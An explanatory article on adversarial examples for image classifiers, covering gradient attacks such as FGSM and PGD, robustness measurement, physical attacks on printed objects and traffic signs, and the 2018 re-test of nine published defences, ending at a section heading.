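# Adversarial examples for image classifiers: why they are hard to eliminate and what robustness costs in accuracy

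## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gives the wrong answer although the correct answer has not changed. In the most familiar example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the colour values of a panda photograph by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees the same panda in both pictures.

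Researchers have studied adversarial examples for image classifiers since 2013 and have proposed many defences, but ordinary classifiers remain vulnerable. The most resistant classifiers still fail on a sizeable share of altered images, and they tend to make more mistakes than ordinary classifiers on unaltered ones. This raises the questions of why adversarial examples are so hard to eliminate and whether a classifier can resist them without becoming less accurate on unaltered images.

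### From pixel values to class scores

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which image files usually store as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Most experiments use one of three public collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*). At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph is 150,528 numbers.

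A neural network passes such a list through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The last layer produces one score per class, a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Training sets the weights using a *loss*, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. For every weight, the training program computes how steeply the loss would change if that weight changed a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

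The same computation also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has one slope for each of the 3,072 pixel values. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the pixel values in the direction that increases the loss.

### The discovery and the linear explanation

Two groups came upon adversarial examples while working on different problems. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied security software such as spam filters and malware detectors in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They treated evasion as an optimisation problem in which the attacker minimises the classifier's "malicious" score while staying within a maximum distance of the original item. Their program follows the gradient in small steps and returns to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step goes too far. It easily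 evaded classifiers that detect malware in PDF files. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes software for such attacks, repeats the team's visual demonstration, in which the program alters a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labels it a 7.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on image recognition with deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label t of their own choosing. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) sets out the method, which minimises

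c · ‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, t)

over the change r. The first term penalises the size of the change, and the second falls as the network comes to label the altered image t. A search over the constant c finds a balance at which the change is small and still works. On photographs the result was invisible to the eye, and in one set of pictures every altered image came out as "ostrich". Much stronger random noise did far less harm. The same altered image often also misled networks with a different design or different training data, a property that researchers call transfer.

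Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas early speculation had attributed them to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w a list of weights and b a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Adding a change η to the image adds w·η to the score. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the most effective way to raise the score is to add ε to every value with a positive weight and subtract ε from every value with a negative one. Doing the reverse lowers the score most. In either case, the small contributions add up to a shift of ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of the weights.

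A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. Suppose a linear model's weights have an average size of m = 0.05 and each value changes by ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. An aligned change, which moves every value in the direction that lowers the score, shifts the score by ε·m·n, or about 4.8. If the direction is instead chosen at random for each value, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.09, assuming weights of equal size. In a two-class model, a score of 2.4 corresponds to a probability of 92%. The aligned change lowers the score to −2.4 and the probability to 8%, while the random change moves the probability by less than a percentage point, even though both change every value by the same amount.

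The ratio between the two shifts is √n, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change this ratio, though it is somewhat lower when the weights differ much in size. The attacker's advantage over random noise therefore grows with the number of pixels, which helps to explain how a classifier can tolerate heavy random noise and yet fail on a change that nobody can see.

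Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a large change to each pixel, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. The same method made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of digits. Training such a network on images with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped. Error rates under attack were still 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, consistent with the idea that random noise almost never points in the harmful direction.

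### What the attacker may do

The claim that a defence resists small changes to an image can be tested only once "small" and the attacker are defined. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a *threat model*, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute by experiment or trivial to refute.

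The capabilities come down to a distance and a limit. For an image x with correct label y, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if its distance from x is at most ε and the classifier's answer for x′ is not y. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Two distances dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length: square the change to every value, add the squares and take the root.

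The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every value up or down by as many as eight steps on the image file's 0–255 scale. On ImageNet it is 4/255. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 robust models with standard ones, uses these four settings and describes the ℓ2 setting as a weaker threat than ℓ∞ at 8/255. This is true of changes spread evenly over the whole image, since an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets all 3,072 values move by only about 2.3 steps each. However, the ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker move a single value by half its range if the others stay fixed, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

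Neither norm matches human sight very well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is imperceptible but produces a large ℓ2 distance, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, while faint noise on a plain surface can be visible and still within budget. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets are a poor match for real threats, but they argue that a classifier that fails under so tight a limit will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions, so passing the test is a minimum requirement.

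Mucsányi and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that anyone who can change pixels inside a system's data stream could simply change the system's answer. They would rather see research on attacks that alter physical objects. This is a fair point about security, but it has less force against the other two reasons Carlini and colleagues give for the research, which are to measure a classifier's worst-case behavior and how far it still is from human perception, because those reasons hold even if nobody ever mounts the attack.

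An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder, so a defence that withstands untargeted attacks has achieved more than one that withstands only targeted attacks. On ImageNet, however, a successful untargeted attack may only make the classifier label a German shepherd as a Doberman, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used targeted attacks there in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

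A *white-box* attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A *black-box* attacker can only submit images and observe the answers, or train a substitute model, attack it, and rely on the resulting adversarial images to fool the target too. Biggio and colleagues tested a version of each. Serious evaluations assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

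### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues carries the linear recipe over to a neural network by putting the gradient in the place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ∇ₓL for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. In steps:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
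2. Compute the slope of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Add ε to each value with a positive slope and subtract ε from each value with a negative one.
4. Set any value that has fallen below 0 to 0, and any value above 1 to 1.

This is cheap, and for a linear two-class model it gives the worst allowed change exactly. In a network the slopes themselves shift as the image changes, so a single long step can miss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work, takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes after each:

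xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π stands for the return to the allowed range. For the ℓ∞ norm the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the slopes at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
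5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the altered image with the highest loss.

Suppose a pixel value begins at 100 on the 0–255 scale, the random start leaves it there, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. Four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the slope of the loss later changes sign, the next step lowers the value. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection shortens the whole change to length ε if it is longer. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the desired wrong label.

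PGD could get stuck at poor local maxima of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist where such a search would not find them.

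The advantage of several steps over one also suggests that the linear explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation directly. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and follow a different linear formula in each. If the explanation held exactly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because neighbouring regions can have nearly the same slopes, and the √n argument only needs slopes to stay roughly the same over a short distance. The explanation follows from simple arithmetic for linear models and is an approximation for deep networks,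 though one accurate enough to build attacks on.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the burden of proof

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines *robust accuracy* as the share of test images for which no change within the budget leads to a wrong answer. Making no change is also within the budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

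Robust accuracy, unlike clean accuracy, is nearly impossible to measure exactly because each image has too many allowed variants to check. At a budget of 8/255, each pixel value can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which gives a CIFAR-10 image about 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants. Testing a random sample of them can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Evaluators therefore run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

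When an attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the misclassification by running the classifier on the altered image and measuring the image's distance from the original. When an attack doesn't succeed, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. For example, if a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack defeats 40 of those 90, its robust accuracy is at most 50%, and a better attack can only lower that figure.

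RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model it was built from.

The same imbalance holds for whole defences. Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only one way around a defence to refute it, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A newly published robustness figure therefore means little until people with an interest in breaking the defence have tried. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench lists the best model in 2026 at 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, figures that have held up so far. An ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy.

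## Demonstrations with printed and 3D-printed objects

RobustBench measures robustness against an attacker who can set every pixel value. An attacker who has to work through a camera can alter an object, but distance, angle, lighting and camera noise also affect the pixel values that reach the classifier. In 2017 there was good reason to hope that these effects would make most adversarial examples fail.

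### Why adversarial examples looked fragile

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would push the correct label out of a network's top five answers. These changes cut AlexNet's top-five accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping each altered photograph to the object in it brought top-five accuracy back to 78.0%. The researchers suggest that training on objects of many sizes and positions lets a network recognise an object after cropping, but that this tolerance does not extend to the adversarial change, which does not look like an object. Once its pixels move, the change no longer lines up with the slopes that the attacker computed.

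The protection is weaker than these figures suggest. The smallest change that works barely moves an image into a wrong class, so a slight disturbance can move it back. When Luo and colleagues used changes of a fixed size that were still invisible or nearly invisible, cropping raised accuracy by only 30 to 40 percentage points. They also found that an attacker who knew the crop in advance could compute a change that worked on it, although a different crop undid the effect of that change too.

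*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested whether altered images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. The researchers printed original and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the resulting pictures to the classifier Inception v3. With FGSM at a budget of 16/255, the classifier got 36.4% of the photographed altered images right, compared with 79.8% of the photographed originals. Printing and photographing the altered images gave almost no protection, since accuracy on the original files of those altered images was 36.3%. When the researchers used only images whose altered files had already fooled the classifier with high confidence, accuracy on the photographed altered images fell to 5.1%.

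Stronger attacks lost more of their effect when photographed. An iterative attack aimed at the label that the classifier considered least likely cut accuracy on the image files to 1.0%, but accuracy on photographs of the printouts was 60.0%, not far below the 71.1% for photographed originals. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to iterative attacks making subtle changes that depend on exact pixel values. They also tested under mild conditions, holding the phone roughly straight above the page and using software to straighten each picture based on markers in the corners.

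In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that movement would remove whatever adversarial effect survived the camera. They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which locates objects in a scene as well as naming them. They printed altered pictures of stop signs and photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half. Because the prints were small, these distances correspond to a real sign several metres away. From the shorter distance, YOLO found signs altered by an iterative attack only 45% as often as unaltered ones. From the longer distance, it found them 96% as often. The team then fixed larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to a stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in all the others, so a car that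 took a majority vote over the frames would have made the right decision.

The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At the longer distance, YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections to disrupt. In a parallel test on a traffic-sign classifier, FGSM signs were more effective from further away, which suggests that each change has a distance at which it works best. Most importantly, none of the attacks tested accounted for distance or angle. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could construct examples that are "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions". If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

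### Optimising over many views at once

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) showed that adversarial examples can work despite the changes that occur between the object and the classifier. Their method, *Expectation Over Transformation* (EOT), includes these changes in the attack's calculation.

An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′ that maximises log P(ŷ | x′), the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label ŷ. This covers a single view. With EOT, the attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, that might occur between the object and the classifier. The attack then maximises

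E[log P(ŷ | t(x′))] − λ · E[‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

where E stands for the average over transformations drawn at random from T.

The first term is higher when the classifier gives the chosen label a high probability across views. Because the term uses logarithms, the attack gains most by improving its worst views. Raising the probability in one view from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to its logarithm, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds only 0.1. An object that works from nearly every side therefore scores better than one that works perfectly from half of them.

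The second term penalises visible change. LAB represents colours as three numbers so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. The attack measures this distance on the transformed images that the classifier receives. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the first term, so a larger λ gives a fainter change and a less reliable attack. Because this is a penalty instead of a fixed limit, the search determines the size of the final change, whereas the usual tests set a budget such as 8/255 or 4/255.

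No program can average over every possible view, so at each step EOT draws a batch of random transformations, applies them to the current x′, and computes the gradient for each view with respect to the pixels of x′. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attack averages them and steps in the resulting direction.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values and a camera captures it in two views. In the first view, the gradient of the target label's score is (2, 3), so raising the first pixel value by one unit adds 2 to the score and raising the second adds 3. In the second view, the gradient is (−4, 3). An attacker who follows the signs of the first view's gradient alone, as in FGSM, takes the step (+1, +1). An attacker who averages the two gradients gets (−1, 3) and takes the step (−1, +1).

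| Step | Score change, first view | Score change, second view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1), from the first view alone | +5 | −1 | +2 |
| (−1, +1), from the averaged gradient | +1 | +7 | +4 |

The single-view step raises the target's score in the first view but lowers it in the second, much as the printed stop signs lost their effect when the distance changed. The averaged step raises the score in both views.

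For a 3D object, the attacker controls the *texture*, the colour pattern that covers the surface, while the classifier receives a picture of the object in some pose. EOT needs the slope of the score with respect to the texture, which means tracing each pixel of the picture back to the surface. This is simple when the pose and lighting are fixed, because each picture pixel is a weighted mix of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole picture is then Mx + b, where x is the texture, M a table of weights and b the background. If a picture pixel takes 70% of its colour from one texture pixel and 30% from another, and the score has a slope of 2 at that picture pixel, it contributes slopes of 1.4 and 0.6 to the two texture pixels. Athalye and colleagues adapted a standard renderer to supply M and b for each new pose. To save time, they reused up to 80% of each batch of 40 views in the next step.

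### A turtle, a baseball and 1,200 digital examples

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT in three experiments on Inception v3, all with randomly chosen target labels. They measured *adversariality*, the share of views in which the classifier gives the target label.

The first experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and transformations that imitate printing a picture and photographing it: rotation by up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling, shifting, brightening or darkening, and noise. The second used ten digital 3D models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target labels each. The virtual camera could view them from any direction. For the third, the team 3D-printed a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso". They added variations in lighting and printed colour to the transformations, then walked around each object and took 100 photographs.

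| Test | Views per item | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 altered photographs | 1,000 | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 altered 3D models | 100 | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Random transformations alone do not explain these failures. The classifier correctly labelled about 70% of the views of the unaltered photographs and models, and it recognised unaltered prints of the turtle and the baseball every time. When the attack missed its target label, the classifier often chose a related one. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster", and the classifier sometimes labelled the baseball "coffee".

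Adversariality varied more among the 3D models than among the photographs, with standard deviations of 21.7 and 4.4 percentage points, because the attack did poorly on a minority of models and targets. Two printed objects are too few to estimate how often the method would succeed on objects in general. However, the turtle disproves the claim that camera movement and noise always undo adversarial examples, since the classifier recognised it in only 2 of 100 photographs.

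Athalye and colleagues report that fooling a classifier under a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. In the two-view example, the averaged step gains only 1 point in the first view, where the single-view step gained 5, so it would have to be five times as large to gain as much there. Each added view can rule out more directions that helped in the others, so the attacker has to make a larger change to compensate. In the experiments, the average distance per pixel in LAB space was about a hundred times greater for the 3D models than for the photographs, although the two experiments set λ differently. Some of the altered objects have patterns that anyone would notice, but people would still not mistake the turtle for a rifle.

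EOT cannot produce an adversarial example that survives every possible transformation. Replacing every pixel with a random value would erase the attacker's change, but it would also erase the turtle. A useful classifier has to recognise objects through ordinary changes of view, so an attacker can plan for those changes. Researchers used the same reasoning to apply EOT against defences that randomly transform each image before classifying it.

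How visible a change must be to survive the camera depends on how much the conditions vary. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the printing experiment of Kurakin and colleagues with six images and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. The attack computes its loss from the classifier's outputs on photographs of the printouts, so it adapts to the distortions of that printer and camera. In many of the tests, the classifier's accuracy on the photographs fell to zero. The images worked poorly when fed to the classifier directly as files, which suggests that the attack had fitted them closely to one printer and camera. The experiment shows that faint changes can survive printing, but not that they would survive as the camera moves around an object.

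### Patches and stickers

An attacker who does not mind being noticed has an easier task. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the limit on how far each pixel may change and limited the area instead. They used a variant of EOT that averages over many photographs as well as over positions, sizes and rotations. This produced a round, brightly coloured sticker that works in scenes the attacker has never seen. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the sticker next to the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

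A photograph of a banana and a strange sticker is a slightly unfair test, because the classifier can give only one label and the sticker is also an object. Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch exploits this limit by being more conspicuous to the network than any real object. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was far less effective than a patch of the same size, so the network was not simply labelling the most toaster-like thing in the scene.

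The patch lies outside the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets that researchers use to score defences, so a model that resisted every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 could still fail against it. The printed patch worked less well on a third-party image-recognition app that the team had not used to train it, where it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Road signs are a more consequential target. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put graffiti-like black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their method also averages over viewing conditions, but it relies partly on photographs of real signs at different distances and angles, because simulated transformations can miss physical effects. The classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all stationary test pictures and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from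 a moving car. Against a second classifier, stickers succeeded in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames.

These results contradict the hope that a moving camera would restore the right answer, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and had full access to them. The classifiers also received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign in the scene first. Lu and his co-workers raised this objection in a reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), they showed that leading detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs.

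The "currently" in their title was justified, because two months later, in December 2017, three of the same researchers published the opposite result in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They made physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, though this required large changes to the objects. Five months earlier, they had told readers not to worry. In both cases, an existing attack had failed because it was not designed for moving cameras or for detectors, and attacks designed for those conditions then worked.

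### Tests on production cars

A car on sale to the public is harder to attack than a research model because its maker keeps the software secret. An attacker has to design signs against a substitute model and hope they also fool the car. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tried this on one production car at a test track in Israel. The team, from the automotive supplier Harman, altered speed-limit signs in shades of grey so that the marks could pass for wear or sun damage. They drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of the car's traffic-sign reader.

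About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did so worked on almost every lap. The signs had been preselected, so this figure does not estimate the chance that an arbitrary altered sign would succeed. Morgulis and colleagues showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen to a different classifier, kept roughly 100 that fooled it from more than 90% of the usable viewing positions, and chose by hand which of those to print. They counted it as a success when a sign unexpectedly froze the sign reader for about a minute, and as a failure when the car ignored a sign, though a missed sign could also matter to a driver who relies on the system. The preselection does not make the result less worrying for a manufacturer, because an attacker can screen candidates in the same way and needs only one sign that works.

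In a broader study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller effect. They tested four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, and computed each against two substitute models. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. The team drove past each altered sign three times.

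In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly on every run. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack worked every time. Success on research models was a poor guide to success on cars. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred the attacks between models. Yet one of the two successes came from the sticker attack, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in the original research. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed against all four cars in this test.

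Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In three of the four cars, the sign reader stores a detected sign until the car passes the sign's position. They showed this by holding up a sign for a second or more, hiding it for as long as a minute and then driving on, and the cars still displayed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while one that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

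Suppose a car stores any sign it detects and has 20 separate chances to detect each one. If an attack hides a real sign with a probability of 90% each time, and the chances are independent, it hides the sign throughout with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A false sign that the car detects with a probability of only 10% each time would appear at least once with a probability of about 88%. Successive video frames are not independent, so the real effect may be smaller, but storage still makes real signs harder to hide and false signs easier to introduce. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for storage, some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

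Storage does not explain all of the failures, however, because all six attacks failed against the stop-sign function of the car that did not store its detections, and the car that twice missed the stop sign did store them. Differences between the cars' networks and the substitute models probably matter too. The test conditions may also have affected the results. For safety, the team drove at 5 miles per hour, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park. A slow approach gives a car more chances to detect a sign, so hiding attacks might work better at normal speeds. The team also tested only hiding attacks on the road, although its analysis suggests that false signs should be easier.

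The two field studies' results, 40% and 6.67%, conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things. Morgulis and colleagues screened many signs for the most promising and tried to make the car misread them, while Wang and colleagues tested existing attacks unchanged and tried to make signs disappear. Together the studies show that some production systems have been vulnerable to signs built without any access to their software, and that an attack that works on one car often fails on another. Neither study gives the probability that an altered sign would cause an accident, which also depends on what the car does with the reading and whether the driver is watching.

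### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers altered the signs and printed the turtles in these experiments. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined the gap between such research and what attackers do, and the paper's title states their main finding. They report abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics to subvert systems built on machine learning, and say that security teams have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises the result more narrowly, saying that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients.

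Lists of "real-world" attacks need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. A recurring problem is that academics carried out the attack themselves, sometimes against a working product, with no malicious purpose. Such cases show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone would want to mount it. The field tests on cars are cases of this kind.

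*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects intruders in computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It reasons that outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients, and that changes requiring no knowledge of the model are much easier to make. These reasons partly apply to images too, but the measurements that describe network traffic constrain one another far more tightly than pixels do. Outsiders also usually cannot query an intrusion detector at all, while anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

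The absence of known attacks is limited evidence that none have occurred, because a car that misses an altered stop sign looks much like one that misses a dirty sign, and investigators would look for an attack only if they suspected one. But the absence would also be expected if attackers choose the easiest method. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or remove it, which also works on human drivers and requires no knowledge of neural networks.

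## The 2018 re-test of nine published defences

By 2018, researchers usually tested their proposed defences with iterative attacks such as PGD, and a growing number of defences appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues showed that many of these attacks had failed for a reason unrelated to robustness. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and a defence can make that gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers call such gradients *obfuscated*.

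To find out how common the problem was, the researchers examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major conference. They included the nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Because they selected papers by a simple rule, they could not pick out the weakest defences.

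The team attacked each defence within the threat model of the defence's own paper. Exceeding the original budget would often have made the attack easy but would not have contradicted the paper's claim. If a defence made random choices, the attacker knew how it made them but not their outcomes. On ImageNet the attacks were targeted and used 1,000 randomly chosen images. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, they were untargeted and covered the whole test set. Each attack ran for 100 to 10,000 steps. Only four of the nine papers had complete source code available, so the team rebuilt the defences. Carlini and colleagues report that this took five times as long as attacking them.

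### What was left of the claimed accuracy

| Defence | Images | Budget | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy in the re-test | Obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 50% | 0% | Shattered |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | – | 5% | Shattered |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | over 60% | 0% | Shattered |
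| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | – | 0% | Stochastic |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 32.8% | 0% | Stochastic |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 46% | 9% | Vanishing |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 96% | 55% | Vanishing |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% | 47% | None found |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 16% | 15% | None found |

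A budget of 0.031 is practically the same as the usual 8/255. The ℓ2 budgets look tiny because the researchers divided the ℓ2 length of the change by the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel digit, 0.005 corresponds to an ordinary ℓ2 length of about 4.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Under attack, six of them kept 9% accuracy or less, and Defense-GAN kept 55%. The other two were adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns, and a variant that adds examples computed against an earlier network. The team could not reduce the accuracy of either one meaningfully below its published figure.

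Two footnotes affect how to read the original table. One applies to thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend, whose inventors also proposed combining them with adversarial training, but the table gives the accuracy of each defence on its own. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a published accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30% in the re-test. Adversarial training alone achieves 47%. The combined model did worse because it had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no extra robustness.

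The other footnote concerns Defense-GAN. Athalye and colleagues write that the principle behind this defence gives 0% accuracy, but that its flaws in practice cause the theoretically best attack to fail.

LID's inventors had proposed it as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, and they told the team that they did not intend it as a defence. Excluding LID, six of the eight remaining defences relied on obfuscated gradients.

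### Shattered gradients and BPDA

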